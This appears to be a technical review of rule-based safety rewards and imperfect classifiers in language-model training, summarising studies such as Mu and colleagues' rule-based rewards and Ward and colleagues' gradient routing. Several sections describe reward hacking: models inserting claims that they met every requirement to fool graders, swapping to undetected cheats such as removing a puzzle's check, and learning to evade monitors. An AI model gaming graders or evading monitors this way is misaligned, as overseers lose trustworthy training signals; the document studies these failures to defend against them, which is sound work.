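A cost model learns the line between safe and unsafe from labelled examples, so changing a rule requires new labels and retraining. The labels may also reflect preferences that are not in the written instructions. When OpenAI had annotators rank responses to requests about self-harm, some favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes this case and proposes a rule-based grader instead, because developers can edit its written rules directly.

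### From written policies to yes-or-no questions

The method starts from a *content policy*, which sorts user requests into categories, and a *behaviour policy*, which assigns each category a type of response. (Here "policy" means a written guideline, not the model in training.) Mu and colleagues used a simplified example covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A request for malware calls for a "hard refusal", which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A user who expresses a wish to die should get a "soft refusal", which acknowledges their distress, encourages them to seek help and declines to provide any method. The model should comply with a request to summarise a news report about a crime.

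Mu and colleagues observed that language models classify more accurately when they answer narrow questions than when they rate a response against a whole policy. They therefore split the policies into 21 *propositions*, which are true-or-false statements about a response, for example that it contains an apology or criticises the user's values. The same proposition can count for or against a response. Encouraging the user to seek professional help, for instance, is required in a soft refusal but is a flaw in a hard refusal.

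The grader is a language model trained only to be helpful, because such models proved more precise at labelling disallowed content. For each proposition, it receives the conversation, a description of the relevant policy and a few worked examples, and can answer only "yes" or "no". The probability of "yes" is called a *feature*. Mu and colleagues multiply the relevant probabilities to estimate how likely the response is to fall into each of five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". These estimates are also features, so a response to a hard-refusal prompt has 20 in total.

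### From answers to a reward

The total reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x,y),$$

where $R_{\text{help}}$ is the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model, $\phi_i$ is a feature and $w_i$ is its weight. To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues needed responses with a known ranking, so they had a model write good and bad ones on purpose. For each prompt that called for a hard refusal, it wrote an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the disallowed content. The weights then minimise a hinge loss, the average over all pairs of

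$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big),$$

where the rules rank $y_a$ above $y_b$. A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better response leads by at least 1. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough.

The example below has invented numbers and only four features. A user asks how to break into a neighbour's car.

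| | Apology | Refuses | Judgemental | Disallowed content | Helpfulness score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Weight* | *0.5* | *1.0* | *−1.5* | *−3.0* | | |
| Short, polite refusal | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.62 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.4 | −0.01 |
| Working instructions | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 1.5 | −1.41 |

The helpfulness score alone would rank the instructions first. Adding the rule-based terms reverses the order, and each response scores more than 1 above the next, so the loss is zero. Suppose the instructions are embedded in a short story, and the grader assigns disallowed content a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.97. The instructions' total reward then rises from −1.41 to 1.20, well above the lecture and only 0.42 below the polite refusal.

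### A sum, not a strict priority

This formula does not put the rules first. In the example, even correctly graded instructions would outrank the polite refusal if their helpfulness score were above 4.53. Fitting makes the rule rankings hold on the fitting data, with a small share of errors, but during training the policy produces responses that were not in that data.

Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, and one of these versions comes closest to putting rules first. They gave the ideal class a weight of 1, the disallowed class −1 and the other classes values in between, then multiplied all the weights by ten. A response classified with certainty as disallowed then starts 20 points behind an ideal one, a gap that a higher helpfulness reward could offset, but not easily. Hand-set weights generally led to more over-refusal than fitted ones, though they could also make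 the model safer. The tenfold version was about as safe as a model trained on human safety rankings, and it refused far fewer harmless requests.

In another test, Mu and colleagues dropped the helpfulness score on safety-related prompts and trained on the rule-based score alone. Over-refusal rose slightly, probably because the helpfulness score makes up for some of the grader's mistakes on harmless requests. A strict priority order would remove that correction.

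### How accurate was the grader?

Mu and colleagues compared graders of four sizes. The table shows how often each answered the yes-or-no questions correctly and how often the resulting total reward ranked a worse response above the ideal one.

| Grader | Extra small | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute relative to the largest | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Propositions judged correctly | 43.78% | 68.05% | 74.84% | 93.63% |
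| Ranking errors, hard-refusal prompts | 5.18% | 0.85% | 0.57% | 0.28% |
| Ranking errors, soft-refusal prompts | 23.23% | 3.54% | 1.01% | 0.51% |
| Ranking errors, comply prompts | 32.67% | 17.33% | 5.43% | 1.52% |

The smallest grader answered less accurately than a coin toss, yet its ranking error rate on hard-refusal prompts was only about 5 per cent. Fitting the weights can compensate for consistent errors, since a weight with the opposite sign makes a reliably wrong answer useful. The grader's probabilities may also rank responses correctly even when they fall on the wrong side of 50 per cent. Hand-set weights can't adapt to the grader's errors, so they depend more on each answer being right.

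When Mu and colleagues trained a medium-sized policy with each grader, safety stayed about the same, but over-refusal fell as grader size increased. The ranking errors suggest that this is because a weak grader still gets most refusal prompts right and makes most of its mistakes on prompts where the model should help. A developer who measured only safety would have seen little difference between a grader with 44 per cent accuracy and one with 94 per cent.

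The average accuracy also hides the result for the most important proposition, whether the response contains disallowed content. The two smallest graders scored 7.36 and 92.52 per cent on it. These figures add up to almost 100, as they would if the first grader nearly always answered "yes" and the second "no". If so, about 7 per cent of the test responses contained disallowed content, and a grader that never flagged anything would have scored about 93 per cent. The largest grader scored 96.87 per cent. Its errors, about 3 per cent of all responses, could all be false positives, or it could have missed as many as four in ten violations. Mu and colleagues had also tuned the grader's instructions by hand on these 518 labelled responses, so its accuracy on new responses may be lower.

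### The trained models

Human evaluators judged three large models: one trained only for helpfulness, one also trained on human rankings of responses to safety-related prompts, and one trained with rule-based rewards.

| Training | No disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8% |
| Human safety data | 100.00% | 84.70% | 91.7% |
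| Rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it weights safety and avoiding over-refusal equally. A strict priority order would instead rank the model trained on human safety data first, even though it refuses 15 per cent of harmless requests. The result therefore supports rule-based rewards as a good way to balance the two goals, which is a different aim from putting compliance first.

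The evaluators did not know which model wrote which response, but they were researchers on the team that developed the method. Only 70 of the prompts called for a hard refusal, so the safety figures depend on few responses. However, three automatic classifiers ranked the models in the same order for safety on a larger set of unsafe prompts from real conversations.

Rules can also correct a reward model that already favours refusal. When Mu and colleagues added the rule-based terms to the reward model trained on human safety data, over-refusal fell by 16 per cent.

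### Mislabelled prompts

Each prompt must be labelled with the type of response it calls for before the grader can score a response. Mu and colleagues automated this labelling too. Human labels agreed with the automatic ones for 85 per cent of the prompts marked "comply", 90 per cent of those marked "hard refusal" and 96 per cent of those marked "soft refusal".

A wrong label distorts the reward even if the grader answers every question correctly. People would have labelled roughly 250 of the training set's 2,537 hard-refusal prompts differently. If one of these was harmless, the grader would still have scored an apology as ideal and a full answer as unacceptable. Labelling a harmful prompt as harmless is probably less serious, because disallowed content counts against a response whatever the label.

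OpenAI later moved away from fixing the response type in advance. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, gave the full calculations when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the user began by asking how to light a pyrogen at a distance. Both versions asked for the same information. The safety score used to train GPT-5 depends on how far the response itself breaks the written specification for its subject, such as privacy or illicit behaviour. Each prompt still needs a subject label, so a labelling mistake could mean the response is graded against the wrong specification.

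### Gaps in the written rules

A grader can apply a rule correctly and still reward the wrong behaviour. Under the 2024 rules, an ideal hard refusal had to contain only the refusal, so a response that also suggested a safe alternative ranked lower. Yuan and colleagues' reward encourages such suggestions, and their evaluation scale gives a bare refusal the lowest of four helpfulness ratings.

Much recent work uses a *rubric*, a list of criteria for judging a response, often written by a language model. *RubricArmor* (2026) shows that these rubrics may omit essential criteria, so a poor response earns full reward. In one example, the rubric checked only whether the response named the right capital city and missed a factual error elsewhere in the response.

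A better grader does not fill such gaps. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions and had strong language models judge the answers. The judges preferred the trained model when they used a rubric but the original model when they did not. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including certain content and had too few criteria to catch these faults, though their evidence is correlational. A list of prohibitions would have a similar weakness if it left out a kind of harm.

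### Misread criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how often graders misjudge the criteria in a rubric. They compared several graders with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The error figures are shares of all judgements.

| Grader | Medical: credited wrongly | Medical: rejected wrongly | Science: credited wrongly | Science: rejected wrongly |
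|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Every grader was more likely to give undeserved credit than to withhold deserved credit, and this tendency was much stronger in the weaker graders. If the criterion is a rule the response must satisfy, undeserved credit is a missed violation. These rubrics measured answer quality rather than safety, so the error rates may not apply to a content policy. The reference is also imperfect. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel's three models with human graders, the models scored only about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages performance across the possible verdicts.

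Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which the grader used in training credited a criterion and all three panel models rejected it. In 36 per cent, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some. In 35 per cent, the grader gave credit for something the response had left out or only implied. The remaining 29 per cent involved a loose match, such as a response on the right topic that never made the required claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting a policy into single propositions, as Mu and colleagues did, should prevent many of the errors with compound criteria but does less about the other two types.

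The effect of a grader's errors also depends on how the reward combines its answers. *AdvancedIF* (2025), a study of instruction following, gives a reward only if the response passes every criterion. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 3 per cent of satisfied criteria and its errors are independent. A perfect response to a rubric with ten criteria would then receive the reward only about 74 per cent of the time. In a weighted sum, each wrong rejection would remove only that criterion's share of the reward.

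The graders in *AdvancedIF* reached 0.656 agreement with human judgements after training on examples and 0.728 after further reinforcement learning. In early experiments, the policy began adding sentences claiming that its response met every requirement, which misled the grader into giving high rewards. Adding two criteria that told the grader to look for such tricks solved the problem in those experiments.

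### Rubrics for individual prompts

More specific instructions can make a safety grader considerably more accurate. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a separate rubric for each prompt in a safety benchmark. The rubrics average 4.5 safety criteria, and each criterion lists exemptions, such as a purely conceptual discussion, to reduce false positives. The table shows how often three language-model judges agreed with human labels on 236 responses.

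| Judge | Generic safety prompt | Policy for the harm category | Rubric for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.29% | 86.86% | 95.34% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.17% | 84.75% | 90.25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.51% | 82.63% | 89.41% |

A detailed policy for the whole category helped little or not at all, which fits Mu and colleagues' observation about narrow questions. The rubrics reduced Hy3's errors from 30 to 11. Hy3 had written the rubrics, which may have given it an advantage, but the other two judges also improved. Trained safety classifiers agreed with the human labels on 69 to 87 per cent of the same responses.

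Li and colleagues used the rubrics for evaluation rather than as a training reward, so a policy could not adapt to them. Experts found 251 of 252 sampled rubrics reasonable. However, the rubrics come from category descriptions drafted by a language model, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that these may miss rare or new harms. *SAVeR²* (2026) applies a similar idea to training and adds several safety scores together. Its grader came closer to human scores when given written guidelines for judging the model's reasoning and final answer.

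Larger samples give similar figures for a single written policy. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), GPT-5-Nano agreed with human safety labels on 91.9 per cent of 16,422 examples in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and 93.0 per cent of 11,708 in WildGuardMix. Despite the higher raw agreement on WildGuardMix, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was lower there (0.766) than on PKU-SafeRLHF (0.838). These values imply that chance alone would have produced about 70 per cent agreement on WildGuardMix and about 50 per cent on PKU-SafeRLHF. Some of the disagreements may not be errors, because the grader's policy included an extra rule against committing to assist with a harmful request, and the datasets' labellers may not have applied that rule.

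### A constitution in strict order

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) extend the approach from a short content policy to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. Claude Opus 4.7 turned the constitution into 329 criteria, and the researchers used 89 of them in their experiments. They left out behaviours that a grader could not judge from the available information, such as deliberately performing below one's ability. A rule about such behaviour can't have priority in the reward, however important it is, because the grader can't score it.

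The reward is again a weighted sum. Gaebler and colleagues fitted the weights to rankings by the model they were training, which was given the full constitution. For Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was positive, although the constitution discourages it. Because sycophancy was a separate criterion, Gaebler and colleagues could see this mistake and correct it by changing the weight.

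They also tested an infinite weight, which turns the sum into a strict priority order. For each prompt, they selected the candidate response that ranked highest under that order, then trained the model on the selected responses. Candidates can tie, as with the whole-number scores in Self-Priority Alignment, so the other criteria still matter.

To measure sycophancy, Gaebler and colleagues asked the trained models to rate the same text after the user said they liked it and after they said they disliked it. Stronger penalties greatly reduced the difference between the ratings but did not eliminate it. They attribute this partly to imprecise grading, since no penalty can stop the more sycophantic of two responses from winning if the grader gives it the lower sycophancy score. Averaging several grades for each response would reduce random errors, but not errors the grader makes every time. Their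 models learned from a fixed pool of candidate responses, so the experiment did not test what happens when a policy can generate new responses and learn which ones the grader misjudges.

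## What does training do with the violations the classifier misses?

When a policy writes its own responses during training, some will be violations that the classifier misses. If those responses also earn a high task reward, training makes them more common. The increase can be large even when the classifier catches 90% of violations.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains with a gate. The starting model writes 1,000 responses to one prompt, and 100 of them are violations. The classifier misses 10 per cent of the violations and flags 5 per cent of the compliant responses. A flagged response gets a reward of 0, a compliant response that passes gets 0.5, and a missed violation gets 1 because it gives the user everything the prompt asked for. With $\beta = 0.1$, the KL-regularised optimum multiplies the starting probability of each response with reward $r$ by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then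 rescales.

| Output | Starting count | Reward | Multiplier | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant, passed | 855 | 0.5 | 148 | 36.5% |
| Violation, passed | 10 | 1 | 22,026 | 63.4% |
| Flagged (45 compliant, 90 violations) | 135 | 0 | 1 | 0.04% |

Training raises missed violations from 1 per cent of the model's output to 63 per cent. The flag rate falls from 13.5 per cent to about 0.04 per cent, so a developer who watched only the flags would think training had almost eliminated violations.

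A harsher penalty on flagged outputs changes almost nothing. Even an infinite penalty would remove only the 0.04 per cent of probability still on flagged outputs, and missed violations would rise from 63.42 to 63.45 per cent of all outputs. The other forms of priority have the same weakness. A Lagrange multiplier has no effect on a violation that the classifier scores as zero, and a strict order treats a missed violation as compliant and ranks it above compliant responses because its task reward is higher.

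A better classifier helps, but less than one might expect. Halving the miss rate to 5 per cent still leaves missed violations at about 46 per cent of the output. The odds of a missed violation against a compliant response that passes are

$$\frac{m}{n}\, e^{\Delta/\beta},$$

where $m$ and $n$ are their starting counts and $\Delta$ is the extra reward for the violation. Here that is $\tfrac{10}{855} \times e^{5}$, or about 1.7 to 1. Halving $m$ only halves the odds, while the exponential multiplies them by 148. To keep missed violations down to 1 per cent of the output, the classifier could miss only about 0.06 per cent of violations.

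The result is much more sensitive to $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Missed violations after training | Flag rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| 0.2 | 12.3% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 63.4% | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | below 0.001% |

A large $\beta$ therefore gives some protection, but it also limits how much the policy can learn about the task. In this example, the flag rate is lowest where the violation rate is highest.

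All of this assumes that a missed violation earns a higher reward than a compliant answer. If both earn 0.5, missed violations rise only slightly, to about 1.2 per cent of the output, because flagged responses disappear. If missed violations earn less, they become rarer. An insult in an answer about gardening probably adds nothing to the task reward, so training does not favour it over a polite answer even if the classifier misses it. The danger is in prompts where breaking the rule makes the answer more useful or the task easier.

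### Random errors and blind spots

The example also assumes that the same ten violations pass every time. Suppose instead that the classifier's errors are random, so that any violation has a 10 per cent chance of passing each time the policy produces it. A violation then earns 0.1 on average, and a compliant response earns 0.475. At $\beta = 0.1$, violations make up about 0.26 per cent of the optimal policy's output, compared with 63 per cent when the errors are fixed, even though the classifier's error rates are the same in both cases.

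A policy can learn to exploit only the classifier errors it can predict. It gains nothing from a violation that passes by chance, because the next one like it will probably be caught. But it can learn to exploit a blind spot, where the classifier reliably misses a recognisable kind of violation. Some blind spots are very easy to learn. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which language-model judges accepted between 35 and 67 per cent of wrong answers that began with a certain stock phrase.

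Much of the recent theory concerns maths and code, where a *verifier*, such as a set of unit tests, checks whether an answer is right. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts corresponds to a missed violation. These papers call it a false positive, whereas a missed violation is a false negative in this report. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask whether such errors only slow learning or can reverse it. They analyse group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

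Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer, and let $J$ be the share of right answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. After GRPO's rescaling, right answers score higher than wrong ones by $J/\sigma$ on average, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The probability of a wrong answer then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\, p^2 (1-p)^2,$$

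where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every other factor is positive, so the direction depends only on the sign of $J$. If the verifier accepts right answers even slightly more often than wrong ones, wrong answers eventually disappear, and more noise only makes this take longer. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding artificial noise to the rewards of Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, on Python problems. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative.

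In the gate example, $J$ starts at $0.95 - 0.10 = 0.85$, yet violations increase during training. The theory does not cover this case, because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted and that all accepted answers earn the same reward. Rad and colleagues note that the acceptance rates may drift as the policy changes, and in this example they change greatly. On the trained policy's outputs, the classifier passes 99.96 per cent of both the violations and the compliant responses. The classifier has not changed, but $J$ is now practically zero because nearly all the remaining violations are of the kind it cannot detect.

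### Training with noisy verifiers

If a developer knows the verifier's average error rates, it is possible to correct for them. Cai and colleagues propose two ways of doing so. Let $\rho_0$ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and $\rho_1$ the share of right answers that it rejects. Their *backward correction* replaces the observed reward $\tilde{R}$, which is 0 or 1, with

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\tilde{R} - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}.$$

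With $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, an accepted answer scores 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. Averaged over the verifier's errors, right answers score exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0. The *forward correction* needs only $\rho_1$. It gives accepted answers a weight of 0.2 and rejected ones −0.8, so on average the updates from right answers cancel and the updates from wrong answers push the policy away from those answers. GRPO's rescaling would cancel the backward correction if the correction came before it, so Cai and colleagues feed the corrected values directly into the policy update.

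With random artificial errors at those rates, both corrections brought performance on six maths benchmarks close to the level reached with perfect rewards. Cai and colleagues then made the errors depend on the format of the answer. The verifier accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 5 per cent of right answers in some formats and 45 per cent in others. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single attempt.

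| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 20.3% |
| Uncorrected rewards | 17.6% |
| Backward correction | 31.2% |
| Forward correction | 31.9% |

Uncorrected training made the model worse, although $J$ was at least 0.35 for every format. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts slow improvement in this case. The model might have recovered in a longer run, but the result is a reason not to judge a verifier by its average error rates alone.

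The corrections do not remove blind spots, because they use average error rates. An accepted answer gets the same corrected score whether it is right or belongs to a class of wrong answers that always passes. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains when error rates vary across responses.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tests a real verifier's errors instead of artificial ones, and cites two earlier results that fit the distinction between random and systematic errors. Plesner and colleagues found that random errors of up to 15 per cent did little harm to training. In controlled arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues found that systematically accepting wrong answers led to outcomes ranging from a mediocre plateau to complete collapse, and that the damage depended more on the pattern of errors than on their overall rate.

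Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 programming tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds. The training runs differed only in the reward, which used either the original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred extra tests per task. The original tests accept certain wrong programs every time, so their errors are persistent. Zhang registered the main comparisons in advance, which left less room to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

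The weak tests rewarded some wrong code. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed them during training but failed the extra tests, and judged about 48 per cent to be wrong. The rest were not proven bugs, because the extra tests also have faults. Rewards under the weak tests overstated performance by 8.37 percentage points. But during training, the share of wrong programs among those rewarded stayed flat in two of the three model families and declined in the third. On new tasks, the model trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher than the one trained with the weak tests, and the statistical upper bound on its lead was 0.75 points.

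This result differs from the gate example because the rewards differ. Here, a wrong program that passes earns the same as a correct one, so the reward doesn't favor it. Zhang also found that the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, and that the most common type showed no sign of deliberate exploitation. These were genuine attempts with bugs, and the model probably could not tell them from correct programs. The experiment shows that persistent errors can be fairly harmless when exploiting them brings no advantage. Zhang tested only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, with fairly short training, and makes no claim beyond that.

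A developer can partly predict where such errors will occur. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count correlated strongly with the amount of wrong code later rewarded on each task (a rank correlation of 0.80). A developer could check a compliance classifier in a similar way, by having people review a sample of the starting model's outputs that the classifier passed for each type of prompt. This could find violations that the model already produces, but it would probably miss those too rare to appear in the sample.

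### Penalising one cheat and getting another

In Zhang's experiment, wrong programs had no advantage over correct ones. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose settings in which cheating is rewarded and the classifier detects only some kinds of cheating. Their main experiment uses Qwen3-8B and a number puzzle called Countdown. The model receives a few whole numbers and a target, and must reach the target with an arithmetic expression that uses each number once. It returns its solution and the test that checks it, and earns full reward if the two agree.

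This lets the model cheat in three ways. It can replace the test with one that always passes, remove the check that each number appears once, or swap the puzzle for an easier one. The classifier detects every case of the always-passing test and none of the other two cheats. After initial training on examples, the model cheated in 4.7 per cent of its attempts, including 2.0 per cent with the always-passing test and 1.6 per cent with the removed check.

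Without intervention, reinforcement learning taught the model to use the detectable cheat in most attempts. When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged attempts, that cheat disappeared, but the model now removed the check in about 26 per cent of attempts, roughly sixteen times the starting rate. The outcome was similar whatever the size of the penalty. In the gate example too, a penalty on flagged outputs leaves the reward for undetected ones unchanged.

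An honest solution and a successful cheat earn the same reward in this puzzle. But the starting model solved only about 60 per cent of puzzles honestly, and a cheat that relaxes the rules presumably succeeds more often. Cheating would then earn a higher average reward, as the gate example assumes. It is also something the model can choose to do, unlike a bug it fails to notice.

A developer would have had no warning of the cheating that the classifier missed. Ward and colleagues ranked the trained models by the measures a developer could see, reward and the rate of detectable cheating. Apart from models trained with their own method, the top-ranked model was one trained with the penalty, and it cheated in 28 per cent of attempts when all types of cheating were counted.

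The same thing happened in simpler settings with SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model. In one, the model answers questions such as what colour a banana is, and the faulty reward gives a small bonus for any of four emphatic words. The classifier detects only three of them, and training with a penalty for flagged answers produced a policy that consistently used the fourth. Removing flagged examples from training, instead of penalising them, also left high rates of undetectable cheating across the six simpler settings. Ward and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which models trained against monitors learned to misbehave without being detected.

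### Changing what learns instead of what pays

Ward and colleagues' remedy, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning (GRAFT), uses the classifier to decide which parameters learn from each response instead of including it in the reward. They freeze the original network and add two small sets of neurons, called the *retain* and *forget* adapters, to every layer. For Qwen3-8B, the two adapters together increase the number of parameters by about 0.7 per cent.

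During training, the model generally responds with both adapters switched on. If the classifier passes a response, both adapters learn from it. If the classifier flags the response, only the forget adapter learns, and its update counts double to make up for the missing update to the retain adapter. Without the doubling, flagged behaviour would spread more slowly, and the classifier would again act as a hidden penalty. Ward and colleagues also train the model on a separate coding task with the forget adapter switched off, so that the model learns to work without that adapter. At the end, they delete the forget adapter.

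The reward for a flagged cheat stays as high as before, so the model gains nothing by switching to an undetected one. With both adapters on, it used the detectable cheat in up to 38 per cent of attempts, and the other cheats did not spread. After Ward and colleagues deleted one adapter, all types of cheating together fell to 1.6 per cent, below the starting rate of 4.7 per cent. The paper's table shows the share of puzzles solved honestly rising from 60.2 to 79.2 per cent, but its text reports a gain of roughly 16 points. The low cheating rate depended on the routing. When both adapters learned from every response, the model still cheated in about 22 per cent of attempts after one was deleted.

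GRAFT can also work when the classifier misses many of the cheats it could in principle detect. In the small settings, Ward and colleagues lowered the share of detectable cheats that were flagged from 100% to 50%, 25% and 10%. GRAFT led to less cheating than a penalty at every level, though often with worse task performance. This fits the idea that the forget adapter can learn a general tendency to cheat from limited examples.

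Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why undetected cheats may have less effect on the retain adapter. A model that already earns a high reward from a detected cheat has less to gain by exploring others, and this seems to have happened in the Countdown experiment. If the forget adapter also makes undetected cheats more likely, those cheats produce smaller updates. And if the forget adapter already represents cheating in general, it may absorb most of an update from an undetected cheat. They describe their evidence for the last two as limited.

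The method can fail if the detected violations do not resemble the undetected ones. In a small setting based on addition, swapping which words the classifier recognised left the final model cheating about 60 per cent of the time. The method can also fail when the model cheats so consistently that it never produces an honest answer to learn from. In one version of a sorting task, a penalty worked slightly better than GRAFT because it encouraged the model to try honest answers. Useful skills may also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when the adapter is removed.

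The experiments also have limits. The classifiers were simple programs with clearly defined blind spots, not language models. Ward and colleagues chose settings in which penalties were known to fail, and did not measure how often they fail in ordinary training. The reinforcement learning covered only tasks with a single response. They also tested a version of the method on a 32-billion-parameter model, but it learned from a fixed set of coding examples and could not adapt to the classifier. When a prompt urged cheating, this model never cheated, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30 per cent of tasks. Without that prompt, the results were less clear.

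With GRAFT, compliance is also no longer the top priority in the reward. The model breaks rules freely during training, and compliance depends on the deletion at the end. Ward and colleagues note that a developer can combine the approaches, for example by using one classifier for the reward and another for routing.

### Training a second classifier to find exploits

A developer could instead keep a classifier in the reward but prepare it for a policy that searches for its errors. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for ordinary reward models by training two models against each other. The Hacker is a language model that is rewarded for responses the reward model scores highly, with a deduction if the Auditor flags a likely exploit. The Auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal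 activations and estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuinely good.

The Auditor learns from answers that people preferred and from suspicious answers by the Hacker. Not every high-scoring Hacker answer is an exploit, so Beigi and colleagues select only answers that score well above the human-preferred answer and have an internal representation that differs from the rejected answer's in an unusual direction. As the Hacker finds new exploits, the Auditor trains on them and on stored exploits it had failed to detect.

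In the second stage, the Auditor no longer changes, and a new policy trains on the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma},$$

where $R$ is the original reward and $\gamma$ sets the severity of the gate. With $\gamma = 3$, a response with $A = 0.9$ keeps about 73 per cent of its reward, and one with $A = 0.2$ keeps less than 1 per cent.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on programming tasks where the model could exploit visible tests. GPT-4 judged which solutions exploited them, and hidden tests measured whether the code worked.

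| Training | Solutions that exploit the tests | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Original reward | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Reward gated by the Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor reduced exploitation by about two-thirds without making the code worse. It also did better than retraining the reward model on the same Hacker answers, so the benefit did not come only from the new data. On a sycophancy test, it cut the rate from 67.6 to 36.4 per cent, close to the 34.1 per cent before reinforcement learning, with almost no loss of helpfulness.

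Still, the Auditor is another imperfect classifier in the reward. The final policy exploited the tests almost five times as often as the starting model. Beigi and colleagues expect the frozen Auditor to remain reliable because it has already faced a Hacker trying to evade it. That is plausible for exploits the Hacker found, but exploits the Hacker missed can still earn nearly the full reward.

The Auditor's accuracy is also uncertain. Beigi and colleagues report that it misjudged between 4 and 9 per cent of each type of response. In another test, it scored a randomly chosen genuine response above a randomly chosen exploit 82 per cent of the time. With error rates that low, this figure would be at least 85 per cent on the same responses, so the two results probably come from different samples.

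The Auditor also transferred poorly between some kinds of exploit. When Beigi and colleagues trained it on either sycophancy or excessive length, it ranked genuine responses above exploits of the other kind about 76 per cent of the time. For transfer between programming exploits and either of those two kinds, the figure was only 55 to 62 per cent, and chance is 50 per cent. A developer who wanted to protect a compliance classifier with an Auditor would therefore need a Hacker that explores many kinds of violation. Beigi and colleagues did not test their method on compliance classifiers, and they note that it may miss problems caused by faults in the human preference data.

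### Why a low flag rate proves little

In the gate example, training reduced the flag rate more than three-hundredfold while violations became about six times as common. Training rewards a low flag rate, which the policy can reach either by complying or by shifting to violations the classifier misses. Measuring the trained policy with the same classifier cannot distinguish the two.

An extremely low flag rate may be a reason for suspicion. If a classifier wrongly flags a random 5 per cent of compliant responses, even a perfectly compliant policy will have a flag rate of 5 per cent. A much lower rate means the policy's outputs now differ from those on which the developer measured the classifier. The explanation may be harmless, for instance that the policy has stopped using alarming words that triggered false positives, but the old error rates no longer apply.

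Using a different classifier is better, but classifiers can disagree widely about the same outputs. Mu and colleagues took 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and sampled five answers to each. Three classifiers judged the answers: the rule-based grader that also supplied the training reward, OpenAI's moderation model, and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. The table shows the share of answers that each rated safe.

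| Model that wrote the answers | Rule-based grader | Moderation model | Llama Guard 2 |
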